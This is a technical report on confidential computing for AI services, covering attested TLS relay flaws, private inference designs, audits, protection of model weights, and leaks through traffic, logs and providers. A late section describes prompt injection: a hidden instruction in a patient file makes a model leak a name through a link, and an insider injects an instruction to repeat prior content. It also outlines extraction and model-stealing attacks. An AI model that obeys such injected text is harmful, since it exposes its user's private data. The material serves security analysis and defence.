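In a relay attack, the evidence comes from a real TEE but the client's data goes to the attacker's machine, which need not have a TEE. In *Intra-handshake.fail*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif to test seven ways of preventing this in protocols that send the report during the handshake. ProVerif searches for attacks by someone who can intercept and alter every message but cannot break the encryption. None of the seven prevented relaying. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods and some of the systems that use them. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard.

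| Method | What the report covers | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta, in an earlier version |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value derived at the start of the handshake | None listed |
| 4 | The server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | None listed |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated version |
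| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 | An IETF draft |

The entry for Meta's earlier version comes from slides by Sardar (2026).

A nonce alone offers little protection, because an attacker can forward it to a real TEE, receive a fresh report and show that report to the client together with the attacker's own key.

Covering the server's public key, as in methods 4 and 6, makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. But if that key leaks, the report offers no further protection. In the earlier key exchange, the client's secret is 6 and its message is 8. With the real server, whose secret is 15, the client would compute a shared value of 2. An attacker with the secret 3 sends 10 as its message, signs it with the leaked key and shares a value of 6 with the client. The report covers only the public key and the nonce, which are the same in both cases, so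 the client cannot detect the attack. If the report also covered the shared value, the client could detect it, because the report would match a shared value of 2 and not the 6 it had computed.

Sardar and colleagues define three levels of protection, depending on whether the report is tied to this shared secret, to the key that encrypts the handshake or to the key that encrypts the user's data. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the implementations analysed reached even the first level. The third may be impossible for a report sent during the handshake, because TLS derives the data key partly from earlier handshake messages, including the certificate that contains the report. The report would have to cover a value that depends on the report itself.

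### How serious the relay attack is

The flaw in Cocos AI is publicly recorded as CVE-2026-33697 and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel processors, and describes an attack that depends on extracting the TEE's temporary private key. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding. They say their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but concede that its security should not depend on that alone.

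An attacker who can freely read a TEE's memory could probably read the prompt without relaying anything. The flaw matters more when only the key leaks. Sardar and colleagues give weak random numbers as one possible cause of such a leak. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, and software that relied on them might generate predictable keys. The researchers have not shown that this happened in any attested TLS system. They have withheld their exploit code and say they took no real data from any system.

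The researchers also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, since TEE.fail has no score and several other attacks score below 6. This comparison is weak because chip makers exclude many physical attacks from their threat models and so may not assign them a score. The highest scores in the researchers' list are for simpler mistakes. Cocos AI could accept an AMD report whose key and nonce field was empty (9.1), and Contrast's policies failed to detect some substituted software images (at least 9.0).

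SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents the seven-method test as part of the research on diversion. Sardar and colleagues treat diversion and relay as independent attacks, so a system can be safe from one and still open to the other. Their relay analysis starts from a protocol in which they had already fixed diversion.

### Replies and repairs

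Sardar and colleagues first reported the relay flaw to a supplier in October 2025. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Confidential Computing Consortium project archived their code, and one vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn. Privasys, another supplier, switched to attestation after the handshake on 4 September.

The researchers' September draft still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable. OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-100835 (2026), published later that month, lists Contrast versions before 1.16.0 as vulnerable to relay attacks, which suggests Edgeless Systems has since released a fix. Meta's October white paper still describes placing the report in the TLS certificate. Because the report covers both the phone's nonce and the VM's public key, a relay attacker would need the VM's private key.

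The researchers recommend completing the handshake first. The client and the TEE then each derive a value from the connection's keys, and the TEE includes it in a new report. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different values, so a report made for one fails on the other. The client must wait for the report before sending the prompt. Miladinovic and colleagues are considering this as a long-term solution, but first plan to tie the report to the handshake key, which reaches the second level.

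Other proposals keep more of the existing software. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present TLSLatch in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. TLSLatch attests that the server's half of the key exchange came from inside the protected VM, blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, and requires no changes to the application. In *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, Kolga and Albers (2026) focus on protecting the private key with a small security module inside the VM.

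*TEE Anchor* rates existing designs more favourably and calls a report that covers the server's certificate "robust" against relaying. This contradicts the seven-method test only if the attacker can obtain the private key, which the researchers allow for.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw lies in the protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. He works for Anjuna, which sells a product that attests a TEE, then gives it a secret and uses the secret to set up the connection. Van Lare argues that this defeats diversion because an impostor could not pass attestation. A machine without a TEE would indeed fail, but in a diversion attack the second machine has a real TEE with the right code, so it could pass and receive the secret unless the service also checks whose machine it is. The secret must also reach the TEE safely, which again depends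 on a private key not leaking.

Attestation after the handshake does not prevent diversion either, because the second TEE can produce a valid report for its own connection. A draft on the IETF website recommends keeping ordinary server authentication alongside attestation and tying the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to the machine. Cocos AI's policy file can already require a particular chip. Meta logs the certificates of AMD chips and a list of authorised hosts, presumably so clients can reject machines outside its data centres.

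However, such lists come from the operator. Sardar noted in 2025 that public cloud customers have to trust the provider for the machine's identity and have no other source for its location. Unless a separate proof of location becomes available, a customer who wants to rule out diversion has to trust the operator about which machines are in its data centre.

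## How AI services use confidential hardware

Even if the machine's owner cannot read the doctor's prompt, it may still be able to tell who sent it. An operator that can identify the sender could steer the request to the one server it has tampered with. If servers keep old conversations, a single break-in can expose them all. Private inference services therefore combine attestation with a way to conceal the sender, and they design their servers to keep no user data.

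### One request from start to finish

Suppose the doctor asks for a summary of the unread messages in a long WhatsApp group chat with colleagues. The phone first has to show that it runs the genuine app, without revealing whose phone it is. According to Meta, the phone does this with anonymous credentials, tokens that a server signs without being able to read them.

In a textbook version, the server publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret. The phone picks the token 9, disguises it with the random number 2 and sends 9 × 2^3 mod 33, which is 6. The server signs this by computing 6^7 mod 33 = 30. The phone halves the result to get 15, which is a valid signature on its token because 15^3 mod 33 = 9. During signing, the server handles only 6 and 30. When the phone later presents 9 and 15, the server can verify its signature but cannot identify which phone requested it.

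The request then travels by Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a protocol that separates the sender's address from the content. The phone encrypts the request with the public key of Meta's gateway and sends it to a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. It forwards the request to the gateway, which can remove the outer layer of encryption but receives only the relay's address. A second, inner layer can be removed only by the TEE. Meta's load balancer picks a server by region, cluster and load, without access to the user's identity.

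This works only if every phone uses the same gateway key. If Meta gave the doctor's phone a unique key, any request encrypted with that key would identify the doctor. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the summary of a security review, lists this as a medium-severity problem. Phones now fetch the key from Fastly, an outside content delivery company. The relay must also be independent. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Apple's private AI service uses Fastly and Cloudflare as relays. If they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that user's request to a compromised server.

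The phone now checks the server's attestation against Cloudflare's log and encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and the chosen TEE hold. Inside the TEE, a program called the orchestrator passes the messages to one or more models in other protected VMs. Some of these models classify the messages, and an observer might guess the result from the amount of data exchanged. Meta says it has designed the system to hide that amount.

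The summary returns to the phone in encrypted form, and the servers do not keep the request. The orchestrator has no database, and the program that runs the model does not keep its KV cache after answering. If the doctor asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the whole conversation again, and the model has to reprocess it. For a conversation of ten turns with 200 tokens each, the model processes 11,000 tokens, whereas a service that kept its cache would process 2,000.

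The hardware does not enforce this forgetting, so users depend on someone having read the program to confirm that it deletes the messages.

Smaller systems use the same basic design. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat prototype from Stanford that creates a new key for every session, so a key stolen later cannot decrypt past conversations.

### What auditors found in Meta's service

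Meta hired outside reviewers before it launched the service. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Several arose because the protected VM accepted input that the attestation did not measure.

In one example, the VM loaded environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, from a file after taking its measurements. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, names a file of extra code to load into the program. An insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message, and the doctor's phone would still have seen the approved measurements. Meta now restricts which characters the variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

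Another problem was that the hypervisor supplies the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have listed a fake device with the right to read the VM's memory, and the VM would then have given the attacker access. Meta replaced the start-up code with a version that verifies the tables.

The phone also accepted the security patch level that the firmware reported about itself, so compromised old firmware could report a newer version. The phone now takes the patch level from AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware cannot forge.

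Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones open, with a written reason for each. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 115 person-days on a separate review of the service. None of the problems described here was a flaw in the chips, and Trail of Bits expects other services to repeat them. A correct attestation report therefore gives information only about the things it measures.

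### How the operators differ

The table compares Meta's service with three others and with Microsoft's Azure, where customers can build a service of their own.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Whom the user still trusts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell and Google's Titan | Published programs; research access to live servers promised for Google Cloud | Apple, which approves all software, and the chip makers | Apple chips since 2024; Google Cloud preview announced June 2026 |
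| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Programs, for eligible researchers | AMD, NVIDIA, Cloudflare, and Meta for physical security | In production |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, Google's TPUs | Hashes of programs; hired auditors saw some source code | Google as a whole, and AMD | In production since November 2025 |
| Azure confidential VMs | AMD SEV-SNP, among others | Measurements of start-up software | AMD, Microsoft's code inside the VM, and whoever builds the service | In production |
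| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | Attestation reports; source code planned | Cohere's program, the chip makers, and Intel as verifier | Available since September 2026 |

Google's service runs its Gemini models on TPUs (tensor processing units), AI chips that Google designs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU servers as a "hardened" platform with protection comparable to a typical TEE. AMD-based confidential VMs handle the steps before and after the model runs.

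The main difference from Meta's design is that Google checks the server's attestation, and the user's phone relies on Google to have done so. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's system for NCC Group, traces the chain of trust. The phone contains a public key, and Google holds the matching private key in an internal service called Keystore. Keystore decrypts a request only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns tasks in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

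Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection against a rogue administrator but not against a decision by Google itself. Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that copies users' data. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPU, the chip that runs the model. That argument is convincing for the TPU but less so for Borg Prime, since a phone could check AMD's signed report on the first server directly, as WhatsApp does. Google's paper does mention attestation over the phone's connection, and the company plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

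The review took 100 person-days and excluded AMD's platform and the phone apps. It found that timing differences in the relay might identify a user under particular conditions. Google replied that traffic from many users makes such identification difficult. The 2025 design discards data at the end of a session, but Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of "Secure Server-Side Memory" in the same service. The name suggests Google has since added, or plans to add, some form of protected storage.

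Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, its first use of another company's data centres. NVIDIA confirms that its Blackwell GPUs run some of the new features there.

In addition to relying on the TEE, Apple counts the host software as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish it. Apple and Google built an open-source version of that software for this purpose, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Attestation for any component that could leak user data must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to fake a server. Apple also lists all the Google hardware in the service in a public-style ledger from which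 it cannot remove entries. This should make it harder to divert requests to a machine elsewhere.

Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the code that reads incoming requests should not expose the private key that a relay attack needs. Apple said in June that these protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple continues to run its own servers in parallel, and that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved or how much capacity Apple has booked.

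Cohere sells to businesses, and each customer gets a separate deployment. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the customer's software uses OHTTP to encrypt requests to a key that the TEE generates. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, is the verifier. Hiding the sender matters less here because all users of a deployment belong to the same customer.

Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, quotes a Cohere director as saying that every answer comes with an attestation report, but found it unclear whether the check happens on each request or only at start-up. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect the prompt, but according to Cohere's documentation, the client checks the deployment before sending any data. Cohere has only announced plans to release the full serving software, so customers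 cannot yet confirm from published source code that it does not save prompts.

Cohere also says the people who run its server clusters cannot see customer data. That requires more than a confidential VM. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential VM and read what is there. Their prototype, EnclaveX, measures the AI program separately and gives the decryption keys only to that program. Cohere instead uses a policy that restricts what can run inside the VM.

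On Azure, Microsoft places its own small hypervisor inside the protected VM, an arrangement its Azure research group described in a 2024 workshop talk. The hypervisor provides a virtual TPM, which records the software that the customer's operating system loads. AMD's secure processor measures the hypervisor, so the customer can verify which version is running but still has to trust Microsoft's code.

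### Detecting misuse in private conversations

A provider that cannot read prompts has trouble noticing when someone uses its model to plan a cyberattack. Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, for instance when an attacker rewords a blocked question hundreds of times, and a service that does not store requests cannot make that comparison.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from September 2026, describes both companies' plans for handling customers' conversations. Anthropic had required business users of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their conversations for 30 days, but promised to replace this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the data on servers the customer chooses. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which would scan conversations automatically and report only a label for the type of activity. At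 that time, neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company says it cannot see.

The scanning program could run inside a TEE, and only the label would leave. Google already filters answers inside confidential VMs, and Meta runs its classifiers inside them. But the user would have to trust the criteria for assigning a label, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published.

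### Running a model on someone else's machines

Attested key release can also protect the model from the company that owns the servers, because only an approved TEE can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out what else the developer needs. (Pattern Labs has since changed its name to Irregular.)

The program in the TEE should be a generic loader that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, runs the model and does nothing else. Like an SGX enclave, it must start without secrets. Since the loader handles both the weights and the prompts, the developer, the user and the machine's owner all have a reason to inspect its source code. If one party controls the build, the others should be able to check it. If the build is not reproducible, analysts can compare the compiled program with the source, though this takes more work.

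Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes delivering the weights in a container image, the standard package for cloud software. The developer encrypts and signs the whole image, which can then pass through ordinary distribution systems but cannot be used until it reaches an approved TEE.

The choice of key service affects how safe the weights are. The cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the access rule and decrypt the weights without breaking into a TEE. Running the key service on the developer's own machines avoids this risk, but the developer must build it securely and implement the attestation checks correctly. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. But the contents of that memory are lost when the machine shuts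 down, so the developer must keep the service running or find another safe place for the key.

The research organisation RAND effectively requires this last option at SL4 and SL5, the top two of its five security levels for model weights. These levels are meant to protect models with dangerous capabilities from attackers up to the most capable states. RAND also requires the TEE to protect against physical attacks, which today's server CPUs do only in part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that developers may need to keep even their own staff away from the weights of such models. One way to do this is to train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave it.

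Anthropic has outlined a design for its own servers in which a small trusted loader runs in a separate virtual machine and controls the AI chip, because not all of the chips it uses fully support confidential computing. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the serving software. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and several engineers must have reviewed the code. Engineers can therefore often change most of the serving software without putting the model weights at risk.

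This design is weaker than the confidential VMs described earlier. The hypervisor keeps the loader separate from other software, so the design cannot protect against an attacker who controls the hypervisor. Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. A second server also decrypts each prompt to turn it into tokens, and Anthropic's outline does not cover that server's security.

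Anthropic is also considering a limit on how fast data can leave any server that holds readable weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter. At 1 MB per second, copying it out would take more than 11 days, while sending a 300-token answer would take a fraction of a second. The limit would slow theft of the weights even if the TEE failed. In 2025, Anthropic described the work as early research and did not commit to a product.

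Google Cloud advertises its Confidential G4 machines, which have NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, for sensitive models as well as private prompts. InfoQ reported in July 2026 that the machines were in preview. Apple now runs its models in Google's data centres, but its announcement covers the protection of user data and does not mention the model weights.

### Training on pooled data

Suppose two hospitals want to fine-tune a model on their combined records, but neither may show its records to the other. They agree on a training program and inspect its source code. Each hospital encrypts its records and sets its own key service to release the decryption key only to a TEE that runs this program. The TEE decrypts both sets of records, trains the model and releases the result. Neither the hospitals nor the cloud company can see records that another party supplied.

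The hardware protects the records that go in, but the result can still reveal something about them. Suppose the program counts patients with a rare disease at two hospitals and reports a total of 60. A hospital that has 25 of these patients can work out that the other has 35. A trained model may reveal much more, because it can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them. So the hospitals also have to agree on who receives the weights. They could give them to nobody and keep the model inside a TEE that releases only its answers to questions.

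Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the result. If one patient's record changes the true total from 59 to 60, noise of a few units in either direction makes it hard to tell whether that patient was included. The same noise would not hide the rough number of patients at the other hospital. The method can also protect hospitals, but this takes far more noise and makes the result less useful.

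Google already uses TEEs to compute statistics on pooled user data. In its confidential federated analytics, open-source software on AMD processors handles the individual records, and Google receives only totals that have been anonymized, for example with differential privacy. Pooling therefore works in production for statistics, but computing them is much simpler than training a language model.

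Pooled training is less mature. Schambach and colleagues' design covers training and fine-tuning, but they measured only inference. The training tests on B200s and B300s did not involve several data owners who distrust one another. Google's Confidential Space offers isolated environments that could host pooled training. NCC Group's *Public Report* on its security describes support for Intel TDX and for Intel's separate attestation service, so participants would not have to rely on Google alone to check what is running.

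### Private evaluation

People who test AI models often keep their questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to do well on the test. Developers want to keep their models' weights secret, so testers usually send their questions to the developer's service, which exposes the questions. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have put the private questions on Anthropic's servers.

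A TEE could protect both the developer's weights and the tester's questions. The developer and tester would agree on a program that loads the encrypted weights and questions, runs the test and releases only the score. Each would check the attestation before releasing its key. The program would also have to keep the model's answers inside the TEE, because an answer often repeats part of the question.

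Even a score reveals something about the correct answers if the developer can repeat the test. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a model scores 70. If the developer submits a version that answers one question differently and the score rises to 71, the new answer must be right. With enough attempts, the developer could work out much of the answer key. The tester should therefore limit the number of runs or report only rounded scores.

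The tester also needs to know that the developer submitted the same model that it offers to the public. The TEE could include a hash of the weights in its report, and the public service could include the same hash in its own attestation. Meta already logs hashes in production for models whose weights it keeps private. None of the operators in the table lists private evaluation as a use of its service. Most of the remaining work is agreeing on a test program that both the developer and the tester trust.

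## What the threat model covers and what it leaves exposed

The three hardware vendors make similar claims about software attacks but different claims about physical attacks. The table summarises AMD's 2020 paper on SEV-SNP, Intel's papers on memory protection and NVIDIA's descriptions of its confidential mode. "Yes" means that the vendor claims protection, not that the protection has always held.

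| Attacker | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromised hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a confidential VM on the CPU |
| Administrator with software access | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a confidential VM on the CPU |
| Malicious device | Yes, until the VM admits it | Yes, until the VM admits it | Yes |
| Someone probing a link | Memory: partial secrecy, no freshness | Memory: no protection from tampering while the VM runs | PCIe: yes. NVLink: from Blackwell on |
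| Someone opening the chip package | No | No | No |
| Someone who only wants to stop the service | No | No | No |

### Attackers who use software

Another tenant is a second customer with a virtual machine on the same server. A TEE is meant to protect the first customer even if the second breaks out of its virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor, so the first three rows have nearly the same answers.

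AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent side-channel attacks on the processor's caches. AMD leaves programmers to write sensitive code, such as encryption libraries, in a way that resists these attacks. AMD also excludes fingerprinting from its threat model, in which the host works out what a VM is running from its memory accesses or performance counters. The readable GPU queues described earlier could give the host similar clues.

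NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* points out that infrastructure providers also cannot fully trust their tenants' programs, which may contain malicious code. A confidential VM hides everything inside it from the operator's scanners, including such code, so the hypervisor still has to confine the program.

An administrator may be able to get a VM's secrets without reading its protected memory from outside, by changing what the VM runs. Phala, a company that rents out confidential VMs, reported an attack of this kind in its *Security incident notice* (2026). A flaw in its management interface let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some customers' VMs. The script ran inside the VMs and may have read passwords and other secrets after the VMs decrypted them. To detect such a change, a customer has to check measurements that include the start-up scripts.

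### Physical access to a running machine

CPU vendors encrypt main memory partly to stop physical theft of data, but their threat models exclude attacks that use devices placed on the memory bus. Anthropic describes encrypted memory as protection against "some forms of physical attack". The forms it covers depend mostly on whether the machine is still running.

Suppose a thief cools a server's memory module so that its contents fade more slowly, then pulls it out. The module holds only ciphertext, and the key never left the processor, so the thief cannot read the doctor's prompt. AMD and Intel both claim to protect against this attack.

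A technician who fits an interposer and leaves the server running can do far more, because the processor keeps decrypting whatever the memory returns. Without freshness protection, the technician can replay old ciphertext and see how the program reacts, and even someone who only reads the memory traffic can see when a value repeats. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer that replayed old data on Intel and AMD servers.

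A customer who accepts the vendors' limits therefore needs someone to guard the building, but proving which building a chip is in remains difficult. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google Cloud's attestation has no real endorsement from the operator for TDX or SEV-SNP. To fill this gap, a project called Proof of Cloud uses witnesses to link a chip to a cloud company.

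### Stopping the service

None of the three vendors promises that a protected program will keep running, since the hypervisor can still pause or delete a VM. AMD deliberately preserves this power so that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine from a malicious VM.

An outage delays the doctor's summary but does not reveal the patient's record. The record can still leak if the doctor's software responds by sending the prompt to an ordinary server. An attacker who cannot break the TEE could then expose the record by switching the TEE off. The software should therefore report an error, or try a second protected service and check its attestation as well.

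The host can also delete encrypted files or refuse to store new ones. A customer who cannot risk losing them needs a copy with another operator.

### Flaws in the attested program

In November 2026 an intruder gained access to confidential requests at NEAR AI, a company that runs language models inside TEEs, without attacking a chip. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the models, and could run code on one server. On 8 November the intruder could have observed the requests that server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

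Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, and that this route can run code contained in the data it receives. An administrator's password should protect the route, but NEAR AI had never set one. The company's own proxy, which should have kept outsiders away from the control routes, had a second bug that let a request through.

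Checking the attestation would not have helped, because the server had loaded the software NEAR AI intended to run. A measurement identifies the code when it is loaded and would not show if an intruder later took control of it.

An outside developer, teemoon, had come close to finding the problem. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI and had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. Miller reports that it noticed the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy blocked access. But it missed both the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Public source code made this review possible, but finding the problem still required recognising how two separate weaknesses could be combined.

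Prompts can also leave the TEE without an intruder, for instance in an error log that the program sends to an outside monitoring system. Tools can expose data too. If the chatbot looks up a rare drug on the web while summarising the patient's record, the search company receives the drug's name, and perhaps more, in a form it can read. NEAR AI's intruder also reached 18 AI agents running outside the TEE and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs.

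### Instructions hidden in the input

Prompt injection uses text to make a model act against its user. A letter in the patient's file could contain, in white type on a white page, an instruction to put the patient's name into a web address and open it. If the model follows the instruction and the program lets it open links, the owner of that address receives the name. The measurements remain correct because the attacker has changed the input, not the program.

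Restrictions in the program can block such routes, but they can also have gaps. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's web page preview through which crafted content could bypass Lockdown Mode's restrictions and send chat data out. OpenAI has since patched the flaw. Running ChatGPT in a TEE would not have blocked this route.

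Miller describes a related weakness in Venice, a service that resells protected models and advertises end-to-end encryption. The user's software encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and names the key that the TEE should use for the answer. But the name of that key travels outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request:

1. An insider at Venice replaces the user's key with their own.
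2. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer with the insider's key.
3. The insider reads the answer.

The researcher known as KTibow, who reported the flaw, added that Venice or Phala could also inject an instruction to repeat all previous content, so that the answer would contain the user's side of the conversation. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem. Putting the reply key inside the encrypted message would prevent the swap, because the insider could not change it there.

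### What a model's answers reveal

Extracting memorised training data from a model can be cheap. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to an earlier version of ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word. One of their methods was to ask the model to repeat a single word forever, which eventually made it output memorised text. A TEE would not have prevented this, because it would have encrypted all these passages and sent them to the person asking.

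Answers can also expose the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for every possible next token. A toy model might have three tokens, one internal number x and the weights 2, 1 and 3. If x is 2, the scores are 4, 2 and 6. If x is 5, they are 10, 5 and 15. Someone who collects enough scores will notice that their ratio is always 2:1:3, which reveals that the model has only one internal number at this step and what the weights are, up to a common factor.

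Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final table of two small OpenAI models, again up to a mathematical ambiguity, but not the other layers. Their method needs detailed information about the scores, so a provider can make the attack much harder by returning only text.

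A competitor can also copy a model using only its text output, by collecting many answers and training another model to imitate them. This does not recover the original weights, but it can reproduce some of the abilities that made them worth protecting. Limits on the number of requests slow this copying, but they are harder to enforce when the service hides who is asking, since one customer can look like many.

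### Reading a topic from packet sizes

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the characters but normally not how many there are. Suppose a chatbot answers "No sign of cancer" in four packets, one per token, and encryption adds 100 bytes to each. The packets are then 102, 105, 103 and 107 bytes long, counting spaces. An eavesdropper on the network subtracts 100 from each and gets the token lengths, 2, 5, 3 and 7, which rule out most other sentences.

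In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained language models to reconstruct text from sequences of token lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Providers can defeat this particular method by padding the packets or grouping tokens.

Encrypted chatbot traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation even when it doesn't reveal the exact words. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft showed this in *Whisper Leak*. They sent chatbots 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using packet sizes and the time between packets.

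The attack worked on most of the 28 models tested. Classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed conversations and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. The researchers estimated that on a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic, the classifier could still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for many models. An internet provider or government could therefore identify some people who ask about a chosen topic, though it would miss most of them.

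The test favoured the attacker, who knew the topic in advance and could train on the same chatbot. Real conversations have several turns and mix subjects, which could make the attack harder. But an eavesdropper who follows one person for months gets many chances to identify a topic.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures: adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets. Each reduced the leak, but none removed it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed answers.

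A stronger remedy is for the service to hold the answer until it is complete and pad it to a round length, so that answers of 1,340 and 1,900 characters are both sent as 2,000. For the 300-token summary timed earlier on a B200, the doctor would wait about 2.5 seconds for the first word. Long answers from large models would take much longer, and the total time would still hint at the length unless the service delayed the answer further.

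A TEE does not stop this attack, because the eavesdropper only needs to observe traffic outside the TEE. The host has an advantage over an outsider because it can also time the data passing through the staging buffers.

### A contract not to keep the prompt

Most customers who want privacy rely on a contract. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts and answers, with exceptions that vary by provider (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The servers still process the prompt as plain text.

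Prem, a company that offers both zero data retention (ZDR) and inference in trusted execution environments (TEEs), lists three risks that remain under a ZDR contract. People with access to the infrastructure could read a prompt during processing. A partner company could break the agreement, and Prem would have no technical means of detecting it. A court could order Prem to hand over whatever data exists at that moment.

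The security company Dragos tested how providers behave in practice. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported the results on 19 November. From July to November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Reading the prompt was the only way to learn these secrets, so any use of one showed that a person or program had read the prompt.

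Dragos found intruders at three providers, none of which had noticed. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest break-in, in which the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the thief tried some of the keys within hours. Some of the requests stolen across the breaches carried the ZDR flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

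Other leaks happened without an intruder. On one marketplace for AI models, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". Dragos did not name the lab at first, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites Reuters as saying that Dragos had identified MiniMax as a company that exposed users' data despite such settings.

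*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports MiniMax's explanation that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties, apart from the link visits. The explanation could account for many of the visits, but the monitoring still stored parts of requests whose senders had asked for no storage.

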